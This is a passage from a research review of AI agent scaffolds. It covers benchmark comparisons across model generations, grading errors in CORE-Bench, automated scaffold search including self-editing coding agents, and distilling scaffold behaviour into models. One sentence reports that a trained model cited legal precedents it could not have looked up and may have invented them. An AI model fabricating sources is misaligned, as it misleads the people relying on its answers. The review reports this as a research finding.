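- *The scaffold* should stay exactly as it was when the oldest model was current, including its prompts.
- *The baseline* should have the same tools, network access and budget as the scaffold.
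- *The tasks* should be absent from every model's training data. They should also be neither so hard that the oldest model fails them all nor so easy that the newest solves nearly all of them.

Researchers should test every model in every scaffold, as *Pairing Matters* (2026) did for lightweight coding models in a full-factorial design. They should also include a scaffold that they retune for each new model, with the same effort each time. If a scaffold left unchanged stopped helping but the retuned one still helped, the old design would be outdated, but scaffolding in general would still be useful.

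The analysis could use Starace's interaction test, replacing the model's identity with its generation, and report the gains in points, errors removed and log-odds. It would need more data than a comparison of two scaffolds, because it measures the difference between two gains, each of them uncertain. If 445 tasks are enough to reliably detect a 5-point gain, the smallest difference between two such gains that they could reliably detect is about 7 points. Detecting that a 10-point gain had fallen by half would take roughly 900 tasks, or repeated runs on fewer.

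Older models are hard to test in practice. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and others would have needed significant changes to the part of the scaffold that handles tool calls. Researchers could avoid losing access by using open-weight models or by running all the tests on a commercial model before its developer withdraws it. They could reduce the scaffold changes by starting with models that already use the current format for tool calls.

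Liu and Han ran one small part of such an experiment by running Claude Opus 5 in a release of Claude Code from a year earlier. On the 45 hardest tasks, it scored within one task of its result in the current release. A year of changes to the scaffold made no visible difference to this model's score, although a test of that size could easily miss a gain of ten points.

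## CORE-Bench: a scaffold whose advantage grew with newer models

METR found no clear advantage for Claude Code on METR's own tasks. But on CORE-Bench Hard, Claude Code beat the benchmark's own scaffold by a wide margin, and its lead seemed to grow with newer Claude models. People cite this result as evidence against the view that scaffolds stop helping as new models arrive.

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of a scientific paper. The agent gets the paper's code and data, but no installation instructions beyond the README. It has to install the right libraries, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group has the highest median in a figure. The 45 tasks come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences.

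The scores come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), run by a team at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025), the paper that introduced it, reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in a standard set-up, which cost about $40,000. HAL typically tests a model in a general scaffold and in one specialised for the benchmark, which for CORE-Bench is CORE-Agent. In late 2025 the researcher Nicholas Carlini submitted another scaffold, which uses Claude Code.

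### Four Claude models in two scaffolds

These scores are from HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* page, with one run per entry. Brackets show 95% Wilson intervals, which account for the small number of tasks.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 28.9% (18–43) | 46.7% (33–61) | 17.8 | 25% | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) | 51.1% (37–65) | 42.2% (29–57) | −8.9 | −18% | −0.36 |
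| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 37.8% (25–52) | 62.2% (48–75) | 24.4 | 39% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 42.2% (29–57) | 77.8% (64–87) | 35.6 | 62% | 1.57 |

Donahue (2026) concluded in *The Harness Moves the Score* that newer Claude generations benefit more from Claude Code than older ones do. He based this on Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 but left out Opus 4.1, which did worse in Claude Code than in CORE-Agent.

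Without Opus 4.1, the evidence that Claude Code's advantage grew is weak. The advantage rose by 17.8 points from Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.5, but treating the runs as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +45 points for that rise. Part of the rise between the two Sonnet models also depends on their reasoning budget. When given a larger budget, *CORE-Agent* scored 33.3% with Sonnet 4 and 44.4% with Sonnet 4.5, and Claude Code's advantage over those runs grew only from six tasks to eight.

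The model that Donahue omitted provides better evidence that Claude Code's advantage grew. Between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, successive models in the same product line, Claude Code went from four tasks behind CORE-Agent to 16 ahead. The interval for that change is about 17 to 72 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Claude Code solved 16 more tasks with the newer model, while CORE-Agent solved four fewer, so someone who upgraded the model but kept CORE-Agent would have seen no improvement.

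### Corrected tasks and a smaller gap

Carlini also noticed that the benchmark had marked some correct answers wrong. The HAL team's announcement, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, reported grading problems in nine tasks. The team regraded eight by hand and dropped one that needed a dataset no longer online. This raised Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code from 78% to 95%. The leaderboard shows a corrected score only for that run, so comparing the 95% with CORE-Agent's uncorrected 42% would be unfair.

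A fuller audit in *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20. Four had both, so 31 of the 45 tasks had at least one problem. One question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key gave the lowest. Another asked for the label of a blue line, which an agent could guess from the plotting library's default colour order. These problems had been hard to notice while agents were too weak to get that far in the tasks.

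Nadgir and colleagues edited 15 tasks, removed 16 and added 10 new ones. They ran seven models on the resulting 39 tasks and tested three of the models in three scaffolds each. The table gives the scores for those three models. The maker's scaffold is Claude Code for the Opus models and Codex for GPT-5.4.

| Model | Maker's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% (76–96) | 82.1% (67–91) | 82.1% (67–91) |
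| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% (80–97) | 82.1% (67–91) | 100% (91–100) |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% (83–99) | 84.6% (70–93) | 51.3% (36–66) |

Claude Code now led CORE-Agent by only three tasks with Opus 4.5, and trailed it by three with Opus 4.6. Its advantage had therefore mostly disappeared with Opus 4.5, where it had been clearest, and didn't carry over to Opus 4.6. It's hard to say why CORE-Agent's score with Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 82%, because the tasks changed and the settings may have changed too.

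The new comparison is also flawed, because CORE-Agent had five hours per task and the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures were timeouts, including one in which Opus 4.6 had already computed the correct answer. CORE-Agent's small lead with Opus 4.6 could easily be due to the extra time. On the other hand, the Opus models had reasoning turned on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent.

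The original series ends with Opus 4.5 because HAL has paused adding new models.

### How the scaffold changed the work

Nadgir and colleagues also tried to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but its results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds. That makes the scaffolds look complementary, although the models would also have solved more tasks with three attempts in the same scaffold than with one.

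The logs provide better evidence that the scaffolds changed how the models worked. In 62% of its CORE-Agent runs, Opus 4.5 got its answer by having a vision model look at a figure. It did this in 3% of its Claude Code runs, where it usually relied on text or computed the value. When the paper's code had run cleanly, reading a figure gave the right answer 93% of the time. Agents that turned to figures after abandoning the original code or giving up were right only about half the time.

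When a paper's code failed, an agent could fix the specific fault or write its own version of the program. Fixes succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. The gap was similar on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both, which suggests that rewrites didn't do worse just because agents used them on harder tasks. Codex used fixes in 82% of cases and CORE-Agent in 49%.

Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the contributions of the scaffold and the model are "not cleanly separable", because the scaffold limits which approaches are available and the model determines how well it uses them. This seems right, since GPT-5.4 did very badly in CORE-Agent, the scaffold in which Opus 4.6 solved everything. Calling CORE-Agent a poor scaffold or GPT-5.4 a weak model would not describe these results.

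### Possible reasons for Claude Code's lead

The large gap with Opus 4.5 on the original tasks is well documented, but its cause has not been established. HAL's announcement suggests two possible causes: Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work with Claude Code, and CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have begun to hold back better models. A third possibility is that newer models are better at using general tools such as a command line.

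A company that makes both a model and a scaffold can use reinforcement learning to train the model inside the scaffold, then adjust the scaffold to suit the trained model. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues suggest in *Just a Wrapper?* that Anthropic may benefit from this, but they label it speculation and say their data can't demonstrate it. If they are right, outside developers' scaffolds could work less well with each new Claude model, even if the model is better overall.

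To show that joint training caused the gap, researchers would need two versions of a model that differ only in whether they were trained inside Claude Code. Later results make a simple version of this explanation less likely, since Opus 4.6 got a perfect score in a scaffold that Anthropic didn't build. GPT-5.4 scored 44 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in CORE-Agent. Most of that gap seems to come from a bad match with CORE-Agent, because GPT-5.4 also scored 33 points higher in OpenCode, another outside scaffold, than in CORE-Agent, though with a higher reasoning setting.

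A model can perform worse in a later version of its own developer's scaffold. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in version 0.122 of Codex than in the later version 0.130.0. In the later version, the model ran about two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as many output tokens. OpenAI may have retuned Codex for newer models in a way that hurt GPT-5.1, but that is a guess.

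The hypothesis about outdated instructions fits the original scores, because Opus 4.5 did no better with CORE-Agent than Opus 4.1. When the HAL team built the benchmark, the best agents solved about 20% of the tasks, so detailed guidance may well have helped. But if the instructions held back strong models in general, Opus 4.6 shouldn't have solved all 39 tasks with CORE-Agent. Rerunning Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 without the instructions would test the hypothesis.

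The direct fixes in the logs make it plausible that newer models gain more from the scaffold because they use general tools better. A model has to diagnose an error before it can fix it, so a scaffold that lets it inspect files and rerun commands helps only if the diagnosis is good. In Anthropic's search tests, filtering by code also helped the stronger model more. But the CORE-Bench logs cover only recent models, so they can't show that older ones used the same tools less well.

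### Models or scaffolds: opposite answers from similar data

Gundlach and colleagues examined whether models or scaffolds account for more of the variation in agents' results, using HAL's scores and costs for 18 models. They had Claude Opus conduct the analysis under their guidance. They predicted each score, in log-odds, from its benchmark and the logarithm of its cost, which together explained about 52% of the variation after adjusting for the number of factors. Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

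In some cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy as the general one for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that progress in algorithms cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal roughly two years of that progress. The comparison uses the cheapest way to reach a given accuracy with each scaffold, which may involve different models, so a developer who changes only the scaffold shouldn't expect to save that much.

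Their result concerns performance at a given price. Stronger models usually cost more, so holding cost constant removes part of the difference between models. Most HAL scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, which makes it difficult to tell whether a high score comes from a good scaffold or easy tasks.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 29,923 runs from the same leaderboard without holding cost constant. It found roughly even odds that models varied more than scaffolds overall, but an 84% probability that scaffolds had more effect than models on which tasks an agent solved. Changing the scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves while leaving its average score about the same.

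The two analyses also seem to contradict each other on CORE-Bench Hard. Gundlach and colleagues found that the models that did best in CORE-Agent tended to do worse in Claude Code. Hardy and colleagues estimated that CORE-Bench Hard preserved the order of models across scaffolds better than any other HAL benchmark, at 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95). But Gundlach and colleagues compared only four Claude models of similar strength, while Hardy and colleagues covered 34 combinations of model and reasoning setting, most of which never ran in Claude Code. Including a wider range of models makes the order look more stable, because a very weak model will rank below a very strong one in almost any scaffold.

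Exgentic, a study by Bandel and colleagues at IBM, reached the opposite conclusion from Gundlach and colleagues. As Rodionov describes it, the study tested five agent designs with five models on six benchmarks. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the overall variation than the choice of design, although the design still mattered for a given model. None of the agents was customised for a particular benchmark, so the comparison left out the kind of specialised scaffold that produced many of the large gains on HAL. Averaging over six benchmarks also hides whether a design helps on some and hurts on others.

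In the 39-task results from Nadgir and colleagues, the shares of variation explained by the model and the scaffold depend heavily on which scaffolds are included. Across the nine scores for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the model accounts for 20% of the variation, the scaffold for 21%, and the interaction between them for 59%. Without the CORE-Agent scores, the scaffold accounts for 88% and the model for 10%, though only about a tenth as much variation remains. Adding a very weak model would increase the model's share again. Such percentages describe the models and scaffolds in a study, so they don't show how much a developer would gain by changing either one.

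The same set of scores can suggest that scaffolds matter more than models, or the reverse. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined public SWE-bench results. The best and worst scaffolds were 15.6 points apart for a typical model, while the best and worst models were 12.0 points apart for a typical scaffold, which suggests that scaffolds matter more. But when the study estimated a separate effect for every model and scaffold, the models' effects spanned 47.9 points and the scaffolds' 37.6. This second calculation is fragile because it used only 20 scores to estimate the effects of ten scaffolds and seven models.

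How much the scaffold matters also depends on the task. Donahue compared pairs of scaffolds running the same model and found a median gap of 31 points on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but only 8 on Online Mind2Web, which tests web browsing. He thinks the gap is smaller where developers have settled on similar designs.

Across all 64 of his pairs, the gap grew by 2.6 points for each year later a model was released. He doesn't give an uncertainty interval for this trend, and each pair measures the gap at only one point in time. The scaffolds also differ from pair to pair. The gap could therefore have widened because developers built better scaffolds for newer models, even if every older scaffold had lost its value.

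## Scaffolds written by AI systems and their transfer to other models

Most of the scaffolds so far follow human designs, but AI systems can now write them too. A coding agent reads the records of another agent's failures, rewrites its prompts and tools, and tests the result, while the model's weights stay fixed. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such changes as typically faster and easier to reverse than weight updates, but less stable.

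An automated search tunes a scaffold to one model and one set of tasks, so its edits may suit how that model behaves but do little for the next one. Researchers have tested this by running finished scaffolds on other models, but almost always on models from the same period rather than successors.

### How the search works

The search looks for the scaffold *H* with the highest average score on a set of tasks, for a fixed model *M*. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Self-Harness*, the same model does the tasks and edits its own scaffold. Each round has five steps:

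1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and the system saves a *trace* of each attempt, which contains its messages, tool calls and test results.
2. The system groups failures that have the same final cause, such as a missing file, and the same underlying behaviour.
3. The model reads a summary of these groups and proposes several small edits, each aimed at one kind of failure.
4. The system tests each edit on the same tasks and on a held-out set whose traces the model never sees.
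5. The system keeps an edit only if the number of solved tasks rises on at least one set and falls on neither. It merges the edits that pass and starts again.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues started from a minimal scaffold and tried three models on three benchmarks. All nine combinations improved, but by very different amounts. GLM-5 rose from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, where an agent works across simulated phone and web applications, but only from 52.0% to 55.5% on SWE-bench Verified. Step 5 uses the held-out tasks to choose the edits, so they are not an independent test. Improvement in all nine combinations is also less surprising because the method rejects every edit that lowers either score.

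Many of the edits correct a particular model's bad habits. MiniMax M2.5's scaffold included an instruction to create the required output file early, and it redirected the model after 50 tool calls. Qwen3.5-35B's scaffold included an instruction not to repeat a failed command unchanged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues intended the edits to be model-specific, since they think good scaffolds inherently are. Such edits are also the most likely to become unnecessary with a better model.

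*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a separate, stronger agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, to write the scaffolds. The system stores the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate in a file system, and the agent chooses what to read and which candidate to build on. A typical run tests about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

In a search for a text-classification scaffold, the median candidate scored 50.0% when the agent could read traces, 34.9% when it got summaries instead, and 34.6% when it got neither. Writing the same number of scaffolds without learning from earlier ones gave a median of 34.0%. But an agent can misread traces. In *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a model reading traces identified a deliberately inserted faulty step, or a step next to it, only 57.3% of the time. VERSE therefore lets the agent run a draft edit before submitting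 it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, a coding agent that edits its own code. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it uses a benchmark score instead of a proof. The system keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code, and usually picks a high-scoring version with few descendants to modify next. It sometimes picks weaker versions, so the search can pass through a bad version on the way to a better one. The best agent's ancestry included two drops in score.

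Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, this search raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified tasks from 20.0% to 50.0%. The agent gave itself more precise tools for viewing and editing files. It also began making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

### A successor in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold

Zhang, Hu and colleagues then ran the starting scaffold and the best discovered one on 200 tasks with two other models. One of these models was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the direct successor of the model used in the search. This seems to be the only clear test of an automatically discovered scaffold on a successor model.

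| Model | Starting scaffold | Discovered scaffold | Gain in points | Errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (used in the search) | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 | 38% | 1.39 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (successor) | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 | 50% | 1.83 |
| o3-mini (from OpenAI) | 23.0% | 33.0% | 10.0 | 13% | 0.50 |

The scaffold gave the next Claude model more than 130% of the original gain on every measure, but it gave o3-mini, another company's model from the same period, only about a third of that gain.

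However, the starting scaffold was a very weak baseline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% in it, no better than its predecessor, but 52.8% in the bare mini-SWE-agent. The starting scaffold's editing tool could only show or replace whole files, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues had deliberately kept the agent simple to make improvements easy to see. Measured against mini-SWE-agent, the discovered scaffold would have added about 7 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score instead of 40.5. The comparison is rough, because mini-SWE-agent's score covers all 500 tasks, but it suggests that much of the lasting gain came from fixing a scaffold that had held both models back.

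The lead also didn't last long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out only four months after its predecessor, and even in mini-SWE-agent it scored slightly above the 50.0% that the predecessor had reached after two weeks of search.

### Transfer between models of the same period

More tests use contemporary models. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports a scaffold found with GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench, and *HarnessCompass* (2026) reports one found with GPT-5.4 and compares it with a bare shell. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tests a downgrade, running a scaffold found with Claude Opus 4.6 on the weaker Haiku 4.5. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B to select a scaffold that retrieves solved examples for olympiad-level maths problems, then ran the scaffold on four other models.

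| Model used in the search | Model tested | Baseline | With scaffold | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 5.3 | 11% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 8.3 | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 73.8% | 3.8 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 35.6% | 5.6 | 8% |
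| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-20B | 47.6% | 50.6% | 3.0 | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4-nano | 23.0% | 31.7% | 8.7 | 11% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4-mini | 28.8% | 30.4% | 1.6 | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 28.6% | 34.9% | 6.3 | 9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 3 Flash | 42.6% | about 46.5% | about 4 | about 7% |

Every model in the table improved, but some of the evidence is weak. MemoHarness's held-out set has only 18 tasks, so a gain of 8.4 points is about one and a half tasks. The harness helped all six other models, with gains ranging from 3.8 points for GPT-4.1 to 23.3 for GLM-5. *MemoHarness* suggests that a strong model may leave less room for improvement, but that probably doesn't explain the small gain for GPT-4.1, which is much older than GPT-5.3-Codex.

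In the maths test, most of the gain came from retrieval itself. An ordinary keyword search over the same half a million solved problems did almost as well, and the discovered scaffold beat it by only 1.3 points on average. The part that transferred was mainly information that none of the models had in their prompts, which is also the part that should survive an upgrade. (Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they had used GPT-OSS-20B to select the scaffold. The average gain on the other four was about 5.1 points.)

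The results are less favourable when researchers swap scaffolds in both directions. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) introduced a search method and reported that a scaffold it found with GPT-5.4 helped every other model it was tried on. Models from other families gained more than those from GPT-5.4's own, perhaps because a stronger model can work out the scaffold's coordination on its own. *SEAGym* (2026) then used the same method with three models and swapped the resulting scaffolds between them. A scaffold found with a DeepSeek model raised GLM's score by 7.3 points but lowered GPT-5.4's by 3.6. The one found with GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4's own score by 5.5 points but lowered GLM's by 7.3.

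*SEAGym* attributes this to the failures behind the edits. DeepSeek's traces led to edits about checking work and recovering from tool errors, while GPT-5.4's led to edits about the required output files. A scaffold helps another model if that model fails in similar ways. If this is right, a developer could get some idea of what will survive an upgrade by checking which old failures the new model repeats.

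A scaffold trained with one model doesn't necessarily work well with others in the same family. *HarnessNet* (2026) reports a scaffold trained with Qwen3.5-9B for a text-based household game. With it, a small Gemma model from Google succeeded in 68.81% of games, while Ornith1.5-9B, a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded in 49.54%. Without a scaffold, both models failed most games.

### How a useful scaffold becomes harmful

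A scaffold search can also overfit to the tasks it uses. *TransHarness* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran several search methods with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, then tested the resulting scaffolds with the same model on a different coding benchmark, DeepSWE. The starting scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, scored 73.2%.

| Search method | Score | Points gained from fixed failures | Points lost from broken successes |
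|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | 69.0% | 12.7 | 16.8 |
| Self-Harness | 73.5% | 13.3 | 13.0 |
| TransHarness | 76.4% | 13.0 | 9.7 |

The three methods fixed about the same number of failures but differed in how many successes they broke. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs, so Self-Harness may have had hardly any effect here.

Xia and colleagues express the trade-off as an equation. If a model solves a share *p* of tasks without the scaffold, and the scaffold fixes a share *r* of its failures and breaks a share *q* of its successes, the score changes by

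(1 − *p*)*r* − *pq*

They use this equation to explain why strong agents are hard to improve, but it also applies when the model changes. Suppose a scaffold fixes 40% of failures and breaks 10% of successes. A model that solves half of the tasks gains 15 percentage points, one that solves 80% gains nothing, and one that solves 90% loses 5 points. The scaffold's two rates are the same in each case, but a stronger model has fewer failures to fix and more successes to break. In practice, both rates will probably change with the model too. Still, the equation shows how an old scaffold can become harmful even if it isn't badly matched to the new model.

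Other teams also found that Meta-Harness's gains didn't carry over well to new tasks. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports that Meta-Harness scaffolds fell below the baseline when moved between two secure-coding benchmarks, scoring 39.3 against a baseline of 42.9 in one direction and 36.7 against 46.7 in the other. In *AutoSaddler*'s test on Haiku 4.5, a Meta-Harness scaffold scored 30.2%, practically the same as the default. Wang, Ge and colleagues got a better result on new tasks from the benchmark used in the search. The scaffold with the best validation score raised the score from 33.95% to 39.20%, but the one from the last round reached only 35.80%.

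All of these teams were promoting a competing or improved method, so they had a reason to find weaknesses in Meta-Harness. Lee and colleagues' own test gave a more positive result. Their text-classification scaffold averaged 73.1% on nine new datasets, against 70.2% for the best earlier method. But for coding, they used the same 89 Terminal-Bench tasks to search for a scaffold and to test it, so Opus 4.6's 76.4% score doesn't show how well the scaffold would do on other tasks.

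### More reliable, or able to do more

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, examined what kind of gain these searches produce. They ran Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 writing the scaffolds, and then had each system attempt every test task 64 or 128 times. For a task with *c* successes in *n* attempts, they estimated the chance that at least one of *k* attempts would succeed as

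1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The average over all tasks is pass@*k*. A scaffold that raises pass@1 but not pass@64 has produced elicitation without expansion.

They also compared a smaller model in the optimised scaffold with a stronger model in the starting scaffold. For three classification tests, the smaller model was GPT-OSS-20B and the stronger one was GPT-OSS-120B. The tests require a model to name the criminal charges in a case (LawBench), a diagnosis (Symptom2Disease) and the chemicals that react to form a given product (USPTO).

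| Test and measure | 20B, starting scaffold | 20B, optimised scaffold | 120B, starting scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| LawBench, pass@1 | 18.86% | 44.00% | 27.95% |
| LawBench, pass@64 | 53.00% | 56.00% | 60.00% |
| Symptom2Disease, pass@1 | 82.08% | 84.66% | 85.08% |
| Symptom2Disease, pass@64 | 95.75% | 94.81% | 95.75% |
| USPTO, pass@1 | 6.25% | 9.64% | 16.94% |
| USPTO, pass@64 | 28.00% | 32.00% | 35.00% |

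On LawBench, the 20B model with the optimised scaffold beat the 120B model by 16.05 points with one attempt. The lead disappeared at 11 attempts, and by 64 attempts the smaller model was 4 points behind. Most of the smaller model's 25.14-point gain was elicitation, with 21.02 points coming from tasks that the starting scaffold had already solved at least once. The optimised scaffold solved seven new tasks but failed four that the starting scaffold had solved.

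The optimised 20B model trailed by four points on LawBench, which is only four tasks, but it also trailed at 64 attempts on the other two tests. In all three repetitions of the search, its average across the three tests was below the 120B model's. The measure may slightly favour the starting scaffold, which gets more varied answers by showing the model different examples on each attempt.

On two of the three tests, four attempts with the starting scaffold solved more tasks than one attempt with the optimised scaffold. On LawBench, the starting scaffold solved 42.15% of tasks within eight attempts, still fewer than the optimised scaffold solved in one. Retries can substitute for a better scaffold only if there is a way to identify the correct answer among the attempts, and nobody has one for a new legal case.

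### Hard questions and George Litto

The other two tests were interactive. On HotpotQA, Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B in optimised scaffolds with Qwen3-32B in the starting scaffold. On AppWorld, they compared GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort in the optimised scaffolds with the same model at high effort in the starting scaffold.

With one attempt per question, both selected scaffolds put the 8B model ahead of the 32B model across all HotpotQA questions. But on the hard subsets of HotpotQA and AppWorld, no selected scaffold beat its stronger reference model at any number of attempts. After 128 attempts on the hard HotpotQA questions, the starting scaffold solved 70.73%, the optimised ones 70.73–73.17%, and the 32B model 78.05%. These percentages imply 41 hard questions, so the gap was only two or three questions. However, all 40 scaffolds proposed in one of the searches also stayed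 below the 32B model. A new search that concentrated on hard questions raised pass@1 from 56.88% to 59.28%, close to the 32B model's 59.51%, and left pass@128 at 73.17%.

Coverage expanded more on AppWorld, where the optimised scaffolds raised it from 82.54% to 88.89–92.06% on hard tasks. The better scaffold tied with high reasoning effort after 128 attempts. Coverage probably grew more than in the classification tests because AppWorld is interactive, so a better action can bring in new information. In the classification tests, the scaffold can only rearrange what it shows the model.

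For example, one HotpotQA question required the name of the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The scaffold searches twice. In the starting version, the second search just restated the question, so the agent never found the abstract about George Litto in 128 attempts and reported that the text didn't mention the producer. The optimised scaffold's second search used the name found in the first results. It retrieved the abstract in 125 of 128 attempts, and the agent answered correctly in 122. This is expansion, because repeating the old search would never have supplied the missing text.

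The gain could still be temporary. The agent already had access to the search tool but lacked a sensible second query. A model that wrote one unprompted would not need the improvement to the scaffold.

The scoring method can also create apparent gains. Under HotpotQA's usual exact-match rule, the 32B model scored lower than the 8B model because it answered in full sentences, such as "Marcy Playground was formed first." A scaffold that only shortened the answers would have seemed to make it much better at the task. Kim and colleagues therefore accepted correct answers inside longer replies.

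### Would a larger model replace the gain?

With one attempt, moving from the 20B to the 120B model in the starting scaffold produced about a third of the discovered code's gain on LawBench, all of it on Symptom2Disease, and three times as much on USPTO. LawBench may be an exception because the discovered code specifies an answer format that a larger model couldn't guess. The code chooses a prompt according to the number and length of the labels. One of these prompts lists the possible labels and allows several answers separated by semicolons, which suits cases with more than one charge.

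The same rule hurt results on Banking77, where each customer query has exactly one label. It selected the same prompt, and the model sometimes gave two labels. Coverage after 64 attempts was 11.33 points lower than with the starting scaffold.

An optimised scaffold also helped the larger, more capable model, but by less. It raised the 120B model's pass@1 on LawBench from 27.95% to 38.66%, a gain 40–48% as large as the smaller model's, depending on the measure. Pass@64 fell slightly, from 60% to 59%, so the benefit was again in reliability.

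On hard tasks, larger models and higher effort matched or beat every selected scaffold, which suggests waiting for a stronger model if one is affordable. But over all HotpotQA questions, an optimised GPT-OSS-20B solved 89.00% within 128 attempts, more than the 85.33% the 120B model solved in the starting scaffold.

Like Starace's GAIA study, this one compares model sizes and levels of reasoning effort, not generations. A successor that had learned to write better search queries or recover from failed commands could achieve more of the gain on its own than a larger model of the same generation could. It could also make better use of the tools, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet apparently did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's scaffold.

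## Training a scaffold's behaviour into the model, and the limits of doing so

New models may learn to do a scaffold's job as a side effect of ordinary training, but researchers can also teach it deliberately. They run a model in a scaffold, keep the traces of successful attempts, train a model on those traces, and then test it without the scaffold. This is a form of *distillation*, in which a *student* model learns to imitate a *teacher*. Here the teacher is the model in the scaffold, and the student is often a copy of the same model.

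### A scaffold that got in the way after training

Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, tried a version of this on Qwen3-8B with two simple scaffolds. One has the model write a plan before solving a maths problem. The other, for classification, gives the model similar solved cases and has it draft an answer, then retrieves cases that support or contradict the draft and has it answer again. During training, the student model answers from the question alone, while a frozen copy of the original model also gets the plan or the retrieved cases. Training moves the student's probability for each next token towards the copy's.

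| Qwen3-8B | Criminal charges (F1) | Reaction types (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no scaffold | 55.3% | 30.1% |
| Original, with scaffold | 60.2% | 79.0% |
| Trained, no scaffold | 69.5% | 90.8% |
| Trained, with scaffold | 68.4% | 83.6% |

The scaffold helped the original model on both tests and hurt the trained one. In one legal case, a man died of a heart attack after a fight. Without the scaffold, the trained model considered both intentional injury and the correct charge, negligent homicide. With it, the scaffold retrieved five cases, all involving intentional injury, and the model stopped considering negligent homicide.

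However, much of the improvement came simply from training on the task. Ordinary reinforcement learning without the scaffold reached 62.4% on criminal charges and 90.0% on reaction types, so the scaffold added less than a point on the second test. The trained model also cited past cases in at least 90% of a sample of its answers, although it had none to look up. It had learned the form of the argument and may have invented some of the cases.

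### Harness-Zero's guiding agent

Those scaffolds only changed the text the model saw. Agent scaffolds also add tools, which can make the simple recipe fail. In *Harness-Zero*, Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol work on 500 chemistry tasks in a scaffold with special tools, then trained the small Qwen3.5-9B on the traces. Without the scaffold, the small model's score fell from 12% to 3%, because it kept calling tools it no longer had.

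Their method therefore replaces the scaffold's fixed code with a guiding agent during training:

1. A coding agent improves a minimal scaffold, which has only a shell tool, over three rounds. It studies the student's failures on training tasks and adds tools, automatic checks, instructions and notes.
2. The researchers adapt these additions into private guidance for the guiding agent. A special tool becomes a recipe for doing the same thing with shell commands, and a check that blocked an action becomes a warning.
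3. The student works in the minimal scaffold. Before each response takes effect, the guiding agent either passes it or replaces it with the smallest correction that will do, written as if by the student.
4. The student trains on the responses that took effect, including the corrections.
5. The researchers remove the guiding agent and its guidance, and test the student in the minimal scaffold.

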